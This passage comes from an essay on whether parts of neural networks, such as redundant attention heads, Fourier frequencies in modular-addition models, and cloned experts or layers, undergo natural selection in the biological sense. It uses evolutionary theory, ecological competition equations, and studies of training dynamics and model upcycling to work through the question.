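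Papale's other conditions are harder for heads to meet. He defines fitness as an individual's capacity to sustain or increase its type's share of the population. In the networks of Singh and colleagues, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, so in a sense this type's share rose from 0% to 100%. But it rose because the heads changed type. If soot had simply dyed every moth in industrial England black, black moths would have become more common without any selection. Heads also fail the condition of regeneration, because no head is ever added. The number of heads stays constant only because none are lost.

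Papale's own example is a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden of hosts and the microbes that live in them. Hosts with more helpful microbes multiply more. The new hosts then go into one pool and the microbes into another, and random draws from both pools form the next generation. Each new combination of host and microbes has so many contributors that none is its parent, yet combinations with many helpful microbes become more common. Zhang and Li agree that this is renewal without lineages but doubt that it can build complex adaptations, because a host and its microbes do not share a fate. If a mutation kills the host, its microbes can often live on elsewhere, and a host and microbe that work well together are unlikely to meet again in the next draw.

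### When the pattern recurs and the performers change

The account that best fits the finding of Tigges and colleagues concerns patterns of interaction rather than individuals. In a 2018 paper that Papale discusses at length, W. Ford Doolittle and S. Andrew Inkpen propose that natural selection can act on these patterns, which they call songs, while the organisms that perform them, the singers, come and go. For example, the bacteria in a gut may break down fibre in the same sequence of chemical steps for decades, while one species replaces another at each step. The pattern lasts because species can survive by performing its steps, and they evolve to do so.

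The three steps for solving the Mary sentence look much like a song. They stayed the same while some of the heads performing them changed, and for a similar reason. Sentences with a repeated name keep appearing in the training text, so the corrections strengthen any head that performs a missing step. Redundancy among heads then allows the pattern to continue, as redundancy among species does in the gut.

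If we accept the comparison, the pattern is what persists, and the heads that carry it out are interchangeable. Redundant heads would not be one another's descendants. Selection among patterns would also require rival patterns. Tigges and colleagues did find a little variation between networks, since the model with 160 million parameters did not use duplicate-token heads, which larger models used. But each model had its own training run, so no model inherited its pattern from another, even where their patterns were similar.

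Papale objects more generally that moving from organisms to patterns does not solve the problem. A critic who thinks the evolution of the individual species explains a community of microbes will think it also explains the community's chemistry. The objection is even stronger for a network, because the corrections to each weight already explain, at least in principle, why the heads perform the three steps, leaving nothing for selection among patterns to explain.

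### What cumulative adaptation needs

Zhang and Li mainly object that accounts of selection without parents lose what makes natural selection worth appealing to. Most people accept that quartz can outlast feldspar, but they dispute whether selection without reproduction can build something as intricate as an eye. Godfrey-Smith separates explanations of how existing types are distributed from explanations of how new ones arise. Selection can contribute to both, because it eliminates poor variants and, by multiplying good ones, makes further improvements more likely.

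Selection among things that reproduce can make a series of changes much more likely. Suppose an improvement needs two changes, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, and a population of a million replaces itself every generation. One member has the first change. If it leaves a single offspring, and each of its descendants does the same, the second change will occur in its line about once in a million generations. If selection spreads the first change to the whole population, the second will occur about once per generation. Things that only survive, such as grains of quartz, cannot gain this advantage, because a grain with the first change does not multiply. Bourrat concedes that without reproduction a series of lucky mutations is nearly impossible unless the population is enormous.

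The accounts can be compared by what one would have to grant in order to admit redundant heads.

| Account | Does it admit redundant heads in ordinary training? | What admitting them would require |
|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith; Zhang and Li | No, because no head produces another | Counting growth in strength as offspring |
| Bourrat's survivors | No, because no head disappears | Deleting some heads, which explains only which ones are left |
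| Papale's minimal selection | Memory yes, differences in fitness no | Counting a head's change of role as the spread of a type |
| Charbonneau; Papale's selection with regeneration | No, because no new heads appear | Counting a head that takes up a role as a new head |
| Doolittle and Inkpen | Only as performers | Treating the method as the thing selected, with no rivals inside the network |

Networks can improve cumulatively without copying, so their improvement does not support the case for heredity. Induction heads develop through thousands of small corrections, each of which builds on the ones before, and this depends on the weights persisting. Living things need to multiply the carriers of a good change because mutations are blind, so each further improvement has to wait for another accident. In training, by contrast, each correction follows the slope of the loss, so a single head can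 go on improving without leaving any copies of itself, as a person improves at the piano by practising.

Bourrat (2019) argues in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?* that if natural selection were the only process at work, offspring would match their parents perfectly, because any mismatch comes from another process, mutation. He still allows that selection can operate with imperfect inheritance, but says that it then operates alongside another process. If we treat each update as a new generation of heads, the corrections take the place of mutation, because they make each head differ from its predecessor. They fall in the second term of Price's equation. Selection among heads contributes nothing because every head leaves exactly one successor, so the corrections account for all of the improvement.

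## Competition between components that do the same job

If every head leaves exactly one successor, no head can push another out of the next generation. Heads still interfere with each other during training, because a head that does a job well leaves less error for the others to learn from. People usually mean this interference when they describe the parts of a network as rivals. Whether it is competition in the Darwinian sense depends on which of two meanings of "competition" is intended.

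### Using up a resource and taking a place

Two mules in a small field compete for grass. Neither can eat grass the other has already eaten, and in a bad year one of them may starve. But mules are almost always sterile, so neither can reduce the number of descendants the other leaves.

A breeder might feed all her hens as much as they want but keep only twenty chicks a year. The hens don't compete for food, but each chick she keeps from one hen takes a place that another hen's chick could have filled. This is reproductive competition, the kind that Godfrey-Smith's scale *α* measures.

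The two kinds usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but only reproductive competition requires that something reproduces.

Research on neural networks has long used the word "competition" for the sharing of a resource. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes "competitive interactions" between the separate patterns that a simple network learns and attributes part of a delay in learning to these interactions, although nothing in the network reproduces.

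### Unequal parts and weight decay

In the toy network of two parts, the parts were equally useful, so they grew by the same percentage and kept the ratio they started with. Now give each part a gain *r*, which is how much one unit of its strength adds to the output:

*y* = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂

Add weight decay too. This is a common addition to training that keeps shrinking every weight by a small fraction, *d*, so that a weight lasts only if the loss keeps pushing it up. The two weights of a part then change at the rates

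d*a*/d*t* = *r*(*T* − *y*)*b* − *d* × *a* and d*b*/d*t* = *r*(*T* − *y*)*a* − *d* × *b*

If *a* and *b* start equal, the strength *s* = *ab* changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*r*(*T* − *y*) − *d*)

A part grows while the remaining error, *T* − *y*, is larger than *d*/*r*, and shrinks when the error is smaller. Let *T* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, and let the gains *r* of parts 1 and 2 be 1 and 0.8. Alone, part 1 would grow until the error was 0.1, and part 2 until it was 0.125. When they train together, part 1 keeps growing after the error falls below 0.125, and from then on part 2 shrinks. If both start at 0.01, they develop as follows.

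| Training time | Part 1 | Part 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.104 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.90 | 0 | 0.100 |

Part 2 first grows substantially, then slowly dies out. When the error is 0.1, its strength falls by 2 × (0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 4% per unit of time, so it halves about every 17 units.

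Without weight decay, both parts survive. They grow until the error reaches zero and then stop changing. Part 1 ends at 0.75 and part 2 at 0.32, so the weaker part still supplies a quarter of the output.

### The ecologists' equation

Ecologists use almost the same equation for species that live on one resource:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*cR* − *m*)

Here *N* is the size of a population, *R* is how much of the resource is left, *c* is how well the species turns the resource into offspring, and *m* is the death rate. In the toy network, the remaining error takes the place of *R*, and each part depletes it. Ecologists use the name R* rule for the principle that the species that can maintain its numbers on the least resource displaces the others. By this rule, part 1 displaces part 2 because it can hold its strength at an error of 0.1 and part 2 cannot.

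Writing out *y* gives the equations in the form that Lotka and Volterra made famous in the 1920s, with products of the two populations:

d*s*₁/d*t* = 2*s*₁(0.9 − *s*₁ − 0.8*s*₂)

d*s*₂/d*t* = 2*s*₂(0.7 − 0.8*s*₁ − 0.64*s*₂)

The two equations match exactly, but the factor in front of the bracket appears in them for different reasons, so the match alone is not a reason to treat strength as a population. Twice as many rabbits have twice as many litters, so a population grows in proportion to its size. A part of the toy network grows in proportion to its strength because the part multiplies two weights, and the correction to each weight is proportional to the other.

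The multiplication causes the exclusion, because without it neither part excludes the other. Suppose that each part has a single weight, *w*, and adds *rw* to the output. The weight then changes at the rate *r*(*T* − *y*) − *d* × *w*, which does not grow with *w*. With the same gains and decay, the error settles at 0.057 and both parts survive, with weights of 0.57 and 0.46, and a part that starts at zero catches up. The parts still compete for the same error. Part 2 would reach 1.08 by itself, so part 1 reduces its strength by more than half.

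*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) gives the general rule for networks that multiply *N* matrices together. Each pattern grows at a rate proportional to its strength to the power 2 − 2/*N*. With one matrix the power is 0, so strength makes no difference. With two it is 1, as for a population with plenty of food, and with three it is 4/3, so stronger patterns grow faster even in percentage terms. Adding a layer therefore changes how much an early lead helps a pattern grow, but the patterns still do not reproduce.

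### Which frequencies survive in modular addition

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, took the ecological comparison further than most. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 40 + 30 = 11 on a clock with 59 hours. A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle and turning addition into rotation. It can place them in order or in steps of a fixed size, and each step size corresponds to a frequency. At frequency *k*, the number *t* sits at an angle of 360° × *kt*/59, and there are 29 different circles.

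The network stores each number as a list of 128 values. These start out random, so they contain a little of every frequency. Ding and colleagues call the amount of a frequency its signal. By the end of training, only three to five frequencies still had much signal. The signal of the others had decayed almost to zero.

To find out which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues made ten random sets of starting lists and trained 50 networks from each, varying the rest of the network and the choice of training examples. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. When they set one frequency's initial signal far above the average, that frequency nearly always survived, and when they set it far below, it rarely did, so the initial signal is a cause of survival. Early growth also mattered. A simple classifier using a frequency's initial signal and its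 growth in the first few steps separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

Weight decay had the effect expected from the toy network. Without it, all the frequencies survived, although the networks failed on additions they had not seen in training. As Ding and colleagues increased the decay, fewer frequencies survived.

They compare the length of the lists to the resource that species share, because networks with longer lists kept more circles. This part of the analogy is doubtful because a circle needs only two dimensions, so 128 dimensions have room for 64 circles at right angles to each other, more than twice the number that exist. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to explain why the other circles disappear, and the remaining error is a better candidate for the shared resource.

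The surviving frequencies also depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could not do the task. With two the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Two were enough, though, if the network started with only its two strongest frequencies. It then reached a loss of about 0.0000001, faster than usual. Two random frequencies were not enough, and networks that started with them ended up with at least three circles. Ding and colleagues suspect that networks usually form a third circle because they tend towards redundancy.

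Another result counts heavily against treating signal as a population, because a population that has died out cannot return. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues set every frequency but one to exactly zero before training, and the network brought several of them back and finished with four circles. A frequency can return from zero, as the strength of a part in the toy network can, because the rest of the network still pushes the lists in its direction.

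Ding and colleagues also tried to fit equations to the way the signals changed. A generalised Lotka–Volterra model with a term for every product of two signals fitted almost perfectly, but it had far too many free coefficients, 435 for the products alone in each frequency's equation. When they used it to calculate a whole trajectory, the errors built up until the calculation broke down. A linear equation did better:

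d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *b*

Here *x* lists the signals of all 29 frequencies, and *A* and *b* are constants. Some entries of *A* were negative, so one frequency held another back, and others were positive. Ding and colleagues fitted the equation to only the first 1,000 steps because, after those steps, weight decay accounted for nearly all the change.

The linear equation is less like ecology than the one it replaced. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, every term in a species' growth is multiplied by the size of its population, because only its own members can produce more of it. In the linear equation, a frequency with no signal can start to grow because of *b* or the signals of other frequencies. The data gave Ding and colleagues no reason to keep the ecological model's representation of breeding. But smooth curves are easy to fit, so a good fit over 1,000 steps doesn't prove that training works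 this way.

### Races without interaction

More recent work on modular addition casts doubt on whether the frequencies interact much. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network of 512 neurons to add on a 23-hour clock, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron's weights start as a mixture of all 11 frequencies, but by the end of training each neuron uses just one. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after an older hypothesis that a randomly initialized network already contains small subnetworks that could learn the task alone.

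He and colleagues write that frequencies "compete within each neuron". Their equations for early training describe something else. For one frequency in one neuron, let *α* be its size in the input weights (this is not Godfrey-Smith's scale) and *β* its size in the output weights. Let *D* be the angle by which the two are out of line. Then

d*α*/d*t* ≈ 2*p* × *αβ* × cos *D* and d*β*/d*t* ≈ *p* × *α*² × cos *D*

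where *p* is the number of hours on the clock. Training also turns *D* towards zero. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest *D* wins. No other frequency appears in these equations, and He and colleagues themselves say that the frequencies grow "without cross-frequency interaction".

An example shows how one frequency can come to dominate anyway. Take two that are already in line, with *β* at 0.010 and 0.009 and *α* in proportion. The equations then give

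*β*(*t*) = *β*₀ / (1 − 2*pβ*₀*t*)

By the time the larger frequency has grown tenfold, to 0.100, the smaller has reached only 0.047, so the lead has grown from 11% to more than 100%. The smaller would have reached 0.047 at the same moment even if the larger had been absent from the start. This is not competition in either sense, since the frequencies neither use up a resource nor take each other's places.

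The equations hold only while the weights are small. Later, the neurons affect one another through a shared, shrinking error, but by then each neuron's winner is largely settled.

Neurons that end up with the same frequency are an example of redundancy without copying. Each of the 11 frequencies has roughly 47 neurons, and in early training each neuron's result depends only on its own random start. Their waves also have different shifts, spread evenly around the circle, whereas a fresh copy would have the same shift as its original. This spread cancels errors when the neurons' outputs are added, so their differences matter as much as their similarities. Differences in frequency matter too. In a test with 128 neurons, He and colleagues found a loss of 1.64 when all of them used one frequency and practically zero when they covered all 11.

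Losing frequencies do not always disappear, however. According to a plain-language account by He and colleagues, the runs that kept all 11 frequencies used the full set of additions and no weight decay. When they held back a quarter of the additions and applied strong weight decay, each neuron's dominant frequency kept growing while the decay removed what was left of the others. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. He and colleagues' proof that one frequency wins assumes a simplified neuron and small starting weights, so the two results are compatible.

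Other work also suggests that weight decay eliminates components that fall behind. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives a survival threshold that weight decay sets equally for all frequencies. The random start and the competition between patterns determine which frequencies cross it. The threshold *d*/*r* in the toy network works similarly. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), strong weight decay concentrated the neurons on a few low frequencies and left the higher ones with little representation.

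The number of competing components that survive also depends partly on the learning rule engineers choose. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different rules to do addition on a 31-hour clock. A rule that equalises credit, meaning how much of the result it attributes to each part of the network, produced a network that relied on more frequencies than the reference network did.

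### A replicator equation written into the training

So far the ecological equations have been descriptions of ordinary training. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, instead build an evolutionary equation into the training itself. Pruning means removing parts of a network that it can do without, and they propose to treat it as the extinction of populations. Each neuron, filter or attention head counts as a population with a mass *p*, and the network multiplies that part's weights by *p*. The mass changes according to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

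d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*φ* − average *φ*)

The fitness *φ* is

*φ* = |slope of the loss with respect to *p*| − *λp*

where *λ* is a small constant that discourages large masses. A part whose fitness is above average gains mass and one below average loses it.

This is an odd measure of fitness because the vertical bars remove the sign of the slope. A neuron that would reduce the loss if it had more mass scores the same as one that would increase the loss by the same amount, so a harmful neuron can gain mass. A useful neuron whose mass is already just right scores zero, because the slope there is zero.

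Shah and Khan tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with a network of 768 hidden neurons. All the masses started at 1.0. After 20 passes through the training images the network classified 98.08% of the test images correctly. They then removed every neuron whose mass was below a threshold, with these results for the replicator equation:

| Threshold for removal | Neurons removed | Test accuracy |
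|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 98.08% |
| 0.7 | 54.8% | 85.73% |
| 0.8 | 63.5% | 79.76% |
| 0.9 | 67.2% | 77.25% |

No neuron had a mass below 0.6, so none had come close to extinction. More than half had fallen to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the researchers then chose a cutoff and removed the neurons below it. The drop in accuracy suggests that many of the removed neurons were still doing useful work. Removing the 35% with the lowest masses caused a smaller loss, leaving accuracy at 95.5%. These results come from a single training run for each version of the method, as Shah and Khan acknowledge.

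They also tried a "normalised" version of the equation, but as written it is the same as the simpler version. They took the identical results as a sign that the simpler version was already stable. A third version adds "mutation", which in biology turns one type into another. In their equation it pulls every mass towards 1/768, so for a neuron with a mass near 1 it only adds a little decay.

Nothing in the method reproduces. The network has 768 neurons from the first step until the researchers remove some, and a neuron whose mass doubles is still one neuron with a larger multiplier. The replicator equation normally describes how the shares of different types change because some leave more offspring, or because individuals imitate the successful ones. Shah and Khan's program applies it to neurons' masses, which change without reproduction or imitation. The arithmetic of selection still works,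 as it does when one counts units of strength instead of individuals. The method may prove useful for ranking neurons, but its use of the equation is not evidence that networks evolve.

### Why redundant parts remain

It is easy to show that two components compete for a shared resource. If one grows stronger when the other is missing from the start of training, both were drawing on the same error. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues trained one at a time showed this effect, most clearly Head 2, which ended up far better at the task when trained alone. But this does not show where either component came from, since unrelated species compete for food just as siblings do.

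There may also be less competition between similar parts than their number suggests. In the toy network, effective competition leaves only one part, so it needs explaining when several heads can do the same job, and there are at least four explanations.

If weight decay is absent or very weak, nothing removes the weaker part. Parts that are equally good keep their starting ratio however strong the decay is. Similarly, Shah and Khan do not expect their method to prune much where many neurons are redundant, because closely matched neurons can stay in balance.

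Training may also stop too early. Once the error has settled, the weaker part shrinks at the rate

2*d*(1 − *r*₂/*r*₁)

With *d* = 0.1 and gains of 1 and 0.8, the weaker part halves every 17 units of time. With gains of 1 and 0.99, halving takes about 350 units. The more alike two parts are, the longer the weaker one lasts, so a finished network could contain many nearly equal parts that further training would eventually have removed.

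Finally, the parts may have other jobs. If part 2 also serves a second output, with a gain of 1 and a target of 1, and part 1 contributes nothing to that output, both parts survive, part 1 with a strength of 0.12 and part 2 with a strength of 0.98. The second job sustains part 2, which then does most of the first job too, although part 1 is better at it. Something like this probably applies to the backup heads of GPT-2 small, since Rushing and Nanda found that these heads move names in other text. Ecologists would say that species in this position have separate niches.

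These explanations make different predictions. If backup heads persist only because training removes them slowly, longer training or stronger weight decay should reduce their number. If they persist because they also do other work, those changes should have little effect, but removing the text on which they do that work from the training data should weaken them. None of the experiments on backup heads in GPT-2 small involved retraining, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

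## Networks in which engineers copy components

No head in GPT-2 small was copied from another head, but engineers do sometimes copy parts of networks, usually because training a large network from random weights is expensive. They train a smaller network, duplicate some of its parts, and continue training the larger network that results. The duplicated parts have a known ancestor, so questions about parents, heredity and competition have clearer answers for them than for backup heads.

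### Duplicating a single unit

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, devised a way to widen a network without changing what it computes. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Unit 1 has incoming weights of 0.5 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.4. Unit 2 has incoming weights of 2 and −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.6. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the units output 2.5 and 1, and the network outputs

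0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6

To duplicate unit 2, the engineer adds a unit 3 with the same incoming weights, 2 and −0.5, and gives both units half of the old outgoing weight, 0.3. The output is then

0.4 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.6

The two networks agree on every input, because unit 3 always outputs the same as unit 2.

Unit 3 passes the test for heredity because if unit 2's first weight had been 3, unit 3's would have been 3 as well. Even details that don't affect the network's output are copied. Doubling unit 2's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight would leave the output unchanged, but unit 3 would then start with incoming weights of 4 and −1. Recently duplicated genes share arbitrary details of this kind.

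The copies may never diverge, however, because parts with identical weights get identical corrections. Suppose the right output is 2, so the remaining error is 0.4, and the step size is 0.1. Training raises the outgoing weight of both copies from 0.3 to 0.34 and their first incoming weight from 2 to 2.012. Duplicate genes, by contrast, diverge because mutations occur separately in each copy. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens therefore add a little random noise to the copies, unless the training uses dropout, which already gives them different corrections. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a gate blends the outputs of two identical parts. Changing the blend doesn't change the output, so the gate's gradient is exactly zero and ordinary training never escapes this state. A shared gradient can make unrelated parts alike and keep true copies from becoming different.

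In the main test of widening, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network learned faster than a standard network with random starting weights and ended with the same accuracy. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies widening to language models, again adding a little noise so that the copies are not identical.

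### Cloning one block into many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, made such models from ordinary trained ones. They replaced half of the feed-forward networks with groups of experts, typically 32, and started each expert as an exact copy of the network it replaced. They carried over each attention head once, unchanged, and only the router started with random weights.

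The experts begin to diverge as training continues because the router sends them different tokens, so they receive different corrections. Adding a small amount of noise to the copies made little or no difference, and adding a lot made the model worse.

After about 50% more training, two upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on a set of language tasks than the original models did with the same extra training. A mixture-of-experts language model trained from random weights needed about 120% of the original model's training computation to catch up.

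That advantage was much smaller in a later test. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that a model trained from random weights caught up with the copied one after using 25% of the computation spent on the original. The original had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the paper suggests that its weights were too settled to leave much room for exploration. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that clones of an overtrained model specialise less easily.

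Engineers have therefore looked for ways to make the clones less alike. *Marco-MoE* (2026) argues that plain cloning makes experts less likely to diversify, and uses a method from *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) that replaces a chosen fraction of each clone's neurons with random ones. *SPRI* (2026) argues that unstructured changes can damage what the original block had learned, and instead varies the clones using parts of the original's weights. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, these methods make inheritance less faithful to gain more variation.

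### How far the copies diverge

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DeRS*, measured how far cloned experts diverged in a model that answers questions about images. Every other layer of the model had four cloned experts. After training, the cosine similarity between each expert and the block it was copied from was above 0.999, as was the similarity between experts. For two weight vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.999 means that the difference between them is about 4.5% of that length. Compressing the differences shrank a layer by 65% with no loss of performance.

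Other experts have diverged much further. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, compared the experts of three language models, including Mixtral, whose origin was undisclosed. The order of the neurons within an expert is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their weights does not change the expert's output. For a few layers, the researchers reordered the neurons of one expert to match another as well as possible and measured how closely the new order matched the old one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

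| Model | How the experts started | Similarity of their weights | Agreement in neuron order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Undisclosed | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Random weights | Near 0 | −0.0002 |
| Grok-1 | Random weights | Near 0 | −0.0003 |

Mixtral's experts probably have a common ancestor, because their matching neurons are in the same order. Separate random starts would not be expected to produce this. The experts also have a similarity of about 0.6 to the corresponding block of Mistral 7B, an earlier model from the same company. If each expert had changed from that block in an unrelated direction, the similarity between any two experts should be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues found. Mistral 7B could be the ancestor or a close relative of it. Comparing the query matrices of backup heads would provide the same kind of evidence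 as the neuron order.

In Grok-1, by contrast, the experts' weights are unrelated, but their outputs were very similar for every token that Lo and colleagues tried from one short phrase. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that experts can be redundant without being copies, as backup heads can.

### Duplicated layers

Copying an entire layer also copies its attention heads, so in some models heads have other heads as parents. *JAI-1* (2025) describes extending a 40-layer model to 64 layers by stacking its first 32 layers and then its last 32, so that layers 9 to 32 of the original occur twice. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes duplicating layers 7 to 29 of a smaller model to reach 48 layers. A copied layer sits at a different depth from its original, so it receives a different running sum and different corrections, and the two can diverge without noise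 or a router.

*UpLoop* (2026) copies layers twice during training. A model that will end with 32 layers starts with 8. The first growth step stacks two copies of these to make 16. After more training, the second step keeps the first four and last four layers and puts three copies of the middle eight between them, making 4 + 24 + 4 = 32. The copies also receive the training rule's running record of past corrections, and each then trains independently.

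Each of the first eight layers has exactly four descendants, however useful it was. Layers 1 to 4 appear once at the start and three times in the middle, and layers 5 to 8 appear three times in the middle and once at the end. There are parents, offspring and even grandparents, but no differences in reproduction for selection to act on.

A network in which engineers have copied components would be the best place to look for a backup head that is a copy of the head it replaces. If an ablated head's clone took over its function, the backup would resemble a duplicate gene in its origin as well as its use.

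### Whether better parts leave more copies

Copying by engineers does not disqualify these cases, since genes also depend on outside machinery to copy them. But in most of these cases, the number of copies a component gets is not connected to its success. Net2Net duplicates units at random, so a unit may be copied several times by luck. Sparse upcycling makes the same number of copies of every block it replaces.

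Some methods choose which components to copy or keep. *FlowGenesis* (2026) splits neurons according to how their activity changes during training, and *Shared-Weights Extender and Gradient Voting for Neural Network Expansion* (2025) reviews several methods that use the slope or curvature of the loss to decide which neurons to split. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) adds experts one at a time during the first 10% of training, and later removes an added expert if disabling it does not raise the loss. This is selection by survival, but it ends early in training.

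The clearest exception is *Bio-inspired Machine Learning* (2022), which makes neurons die and reproduce. In one experiment, the program paused training every 500 passes through the data, removed neurons whose efficiency was below a cutoff, up to half of a layer, and replaced them with copies of the most efficient ones. With a well-chosen cutoff, the network learned better. If the offspring of efficient neurons also tend to be efficient, these neurons form a Darwinian population inside a single network, though this required a special program. *PathNet* (2017) instead uses evolution to choose which of a network's weights gradient descent will train, and copies no weights.

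Companies also copy experts after training, to serve many users at once. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system that detects the busiest experts, places extra copies of them on other chips, and revises the choice about every ten minutes. One stage of processing has 32 places for extra copies, so a copy of one expert takes a place that another could have had. This closely resembles reproductive competition, but the number of copies an expert gets next time depends on its workload, not on how many copies it has now. The copies also do not change while they are in use, so the process creates no new kinds of expert, just as a library creates no new novels by ordering more copies of popular ones.

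### Copying whole networks

Engineers routinely copy whole networks. Saving a checkpoint, a file with all the weights at some point in training, makes a copy. If training simply continues, the network persists, as a head does from one update to the next. But if several people each load the same checkpoint and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on different text, they produce several new networks with one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, whose weights it started from.

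Families of related models can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and traces the "inheritance and mutation" of traits between relatives. The traits come from the models' published descriptions, not from their weights, so they partly reflect what developers write. Some models have more than one parent because developers make them by merging others.

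A child model receives its parent's attention heads along with everything else. Some of these are retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage earlier in a long text and copy information from it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that chat models and versions adapted to longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the models they came from. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares heads at the same layer and position before and after continued training. In one group of models, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all the original ones remained.

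A head in a fine-tuned model has a parent, the head in the same position in the earlier model. In a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, the backup head 10.6 would descend from the original head 10.6, and the name movers would descend from the original name movers. The fine-tuned model inherits the redundancy between them, but this does not make the backup a descendant of the head it can replace.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, added selection. They trained between 10 and 80 networks at once, each with its own settings, such as the step size. In one version, the program replaces the weights and settings of a network that scores in the bottom 20% with those of a network picked at random from the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and gradient descent continues.

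Suppose there are 20 networks with scores from 1 to 20, and all the replacements happen at once. The bottom four leave no successors, the middle twelve leave one each, and the top four leave two each on average. The average score rises from 10.5 to about 13.7 before any further training, and the selection term of Price's equation accounts for the whole rise. Because the number of places is fixed, each extra copy of one network displaces another. Variation, heredity and reproductive competition are all present, even without counting strength as offspring.

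The method improved results on video games, translation and image generation. On four Atari games, the average score rose from 147% to 181% of human performance. Copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. In each of the two experiments for which the researchers drew family trees, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. No new lines can enter the population, so the number of original lines can only fall. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that the method is also greedy, and that selecting whatever scores best now can lower performance later in training.

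The program ranks whole networks by their scores and copies all of a network's weights together, so the network is the unit that reproduces. A useless head in the best network leaves as many copies as that network's most useful head. Heads in the same position in different networks compete for a place, somewhat as alleles do, but the method never swaps heads between networks, so a head can spread only with the rest of its network. Dawkins would count the whole genome as one replicator in a species without sex, and by the same reasoning the full set of weights is the replicator here.

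Merging models can copy some components and average others. The method in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines several fine-tuned versions of a model by keeping each version's feed-forward networks unchanged as separate experts and averaging everything else. Each attention head in the new model is therefore an average of the heads in the same position in all the parents.

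## Subnetworks as units of selection

When engineers copy a trained network, they copy its useless heads along with its useful ones. Ordinary training copies nothing, but it changes each head's weights according to that head's effect on the loss. This difference in how heads are changed is the best reason for calling a subnetwork (a set of components that together carry out some function) a unit of selection. It supports the claim that a subnetwork is an interactor, but not that it is a replicator.

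### Interactors with nothing to sort

In Hull's scheme, an interactor meets its environment as a whole, which causes some replicators to spread more than others. An induction circuit fits the first half of this description fairly well. Its previous-token head and induction head are of little use without each other, so they tend to grow together or not at all, like the two weights of a part in the toy network.

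It is less clear where a subnetwork ends. The heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, each with some effect on the loss. Wang and colleagues chose their backup heads using a threshold they called arbitrary. Biologists have the same difficulty with groups of organisms. *Design for an Individual* (Watson et al., 2022) cites Bourrat's point that one can draw a boundary around any collection and measure how its traits vary with its success. The measurement does not show that the collection causes anything. These unclear boundaries are a reason to treat being an interactor as a matter of degree, since some sets of heads are clearly more cohesive than others.

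The second half of Hull's description is harder to meet because it requires replicators. The weights are the only candidates, and each has exactly one successor at every update, so none spreads.

A defender of subnetworks as units of selection could appeal to Gould, who argued that interactors are the real causes in selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that genes matter only as "items for bookkeeping". If so, selection might occur without replicators, and only the record of it would be missing. But a count of genes records that dark moths left more descendants than pale ones, and no such event occurs in training. A subnetwork is therefore not an interactor in Hull's sense.

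The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd added to Hull's questions by asking which entity benefits from selection in the long run and which has the adaptations. A name mover can be said to have an adaptation, since training fitted its weights to a task. But for Dawkins, the long-term beneficiary is a gene whose copies spread, and a name mover has no copies within its network.

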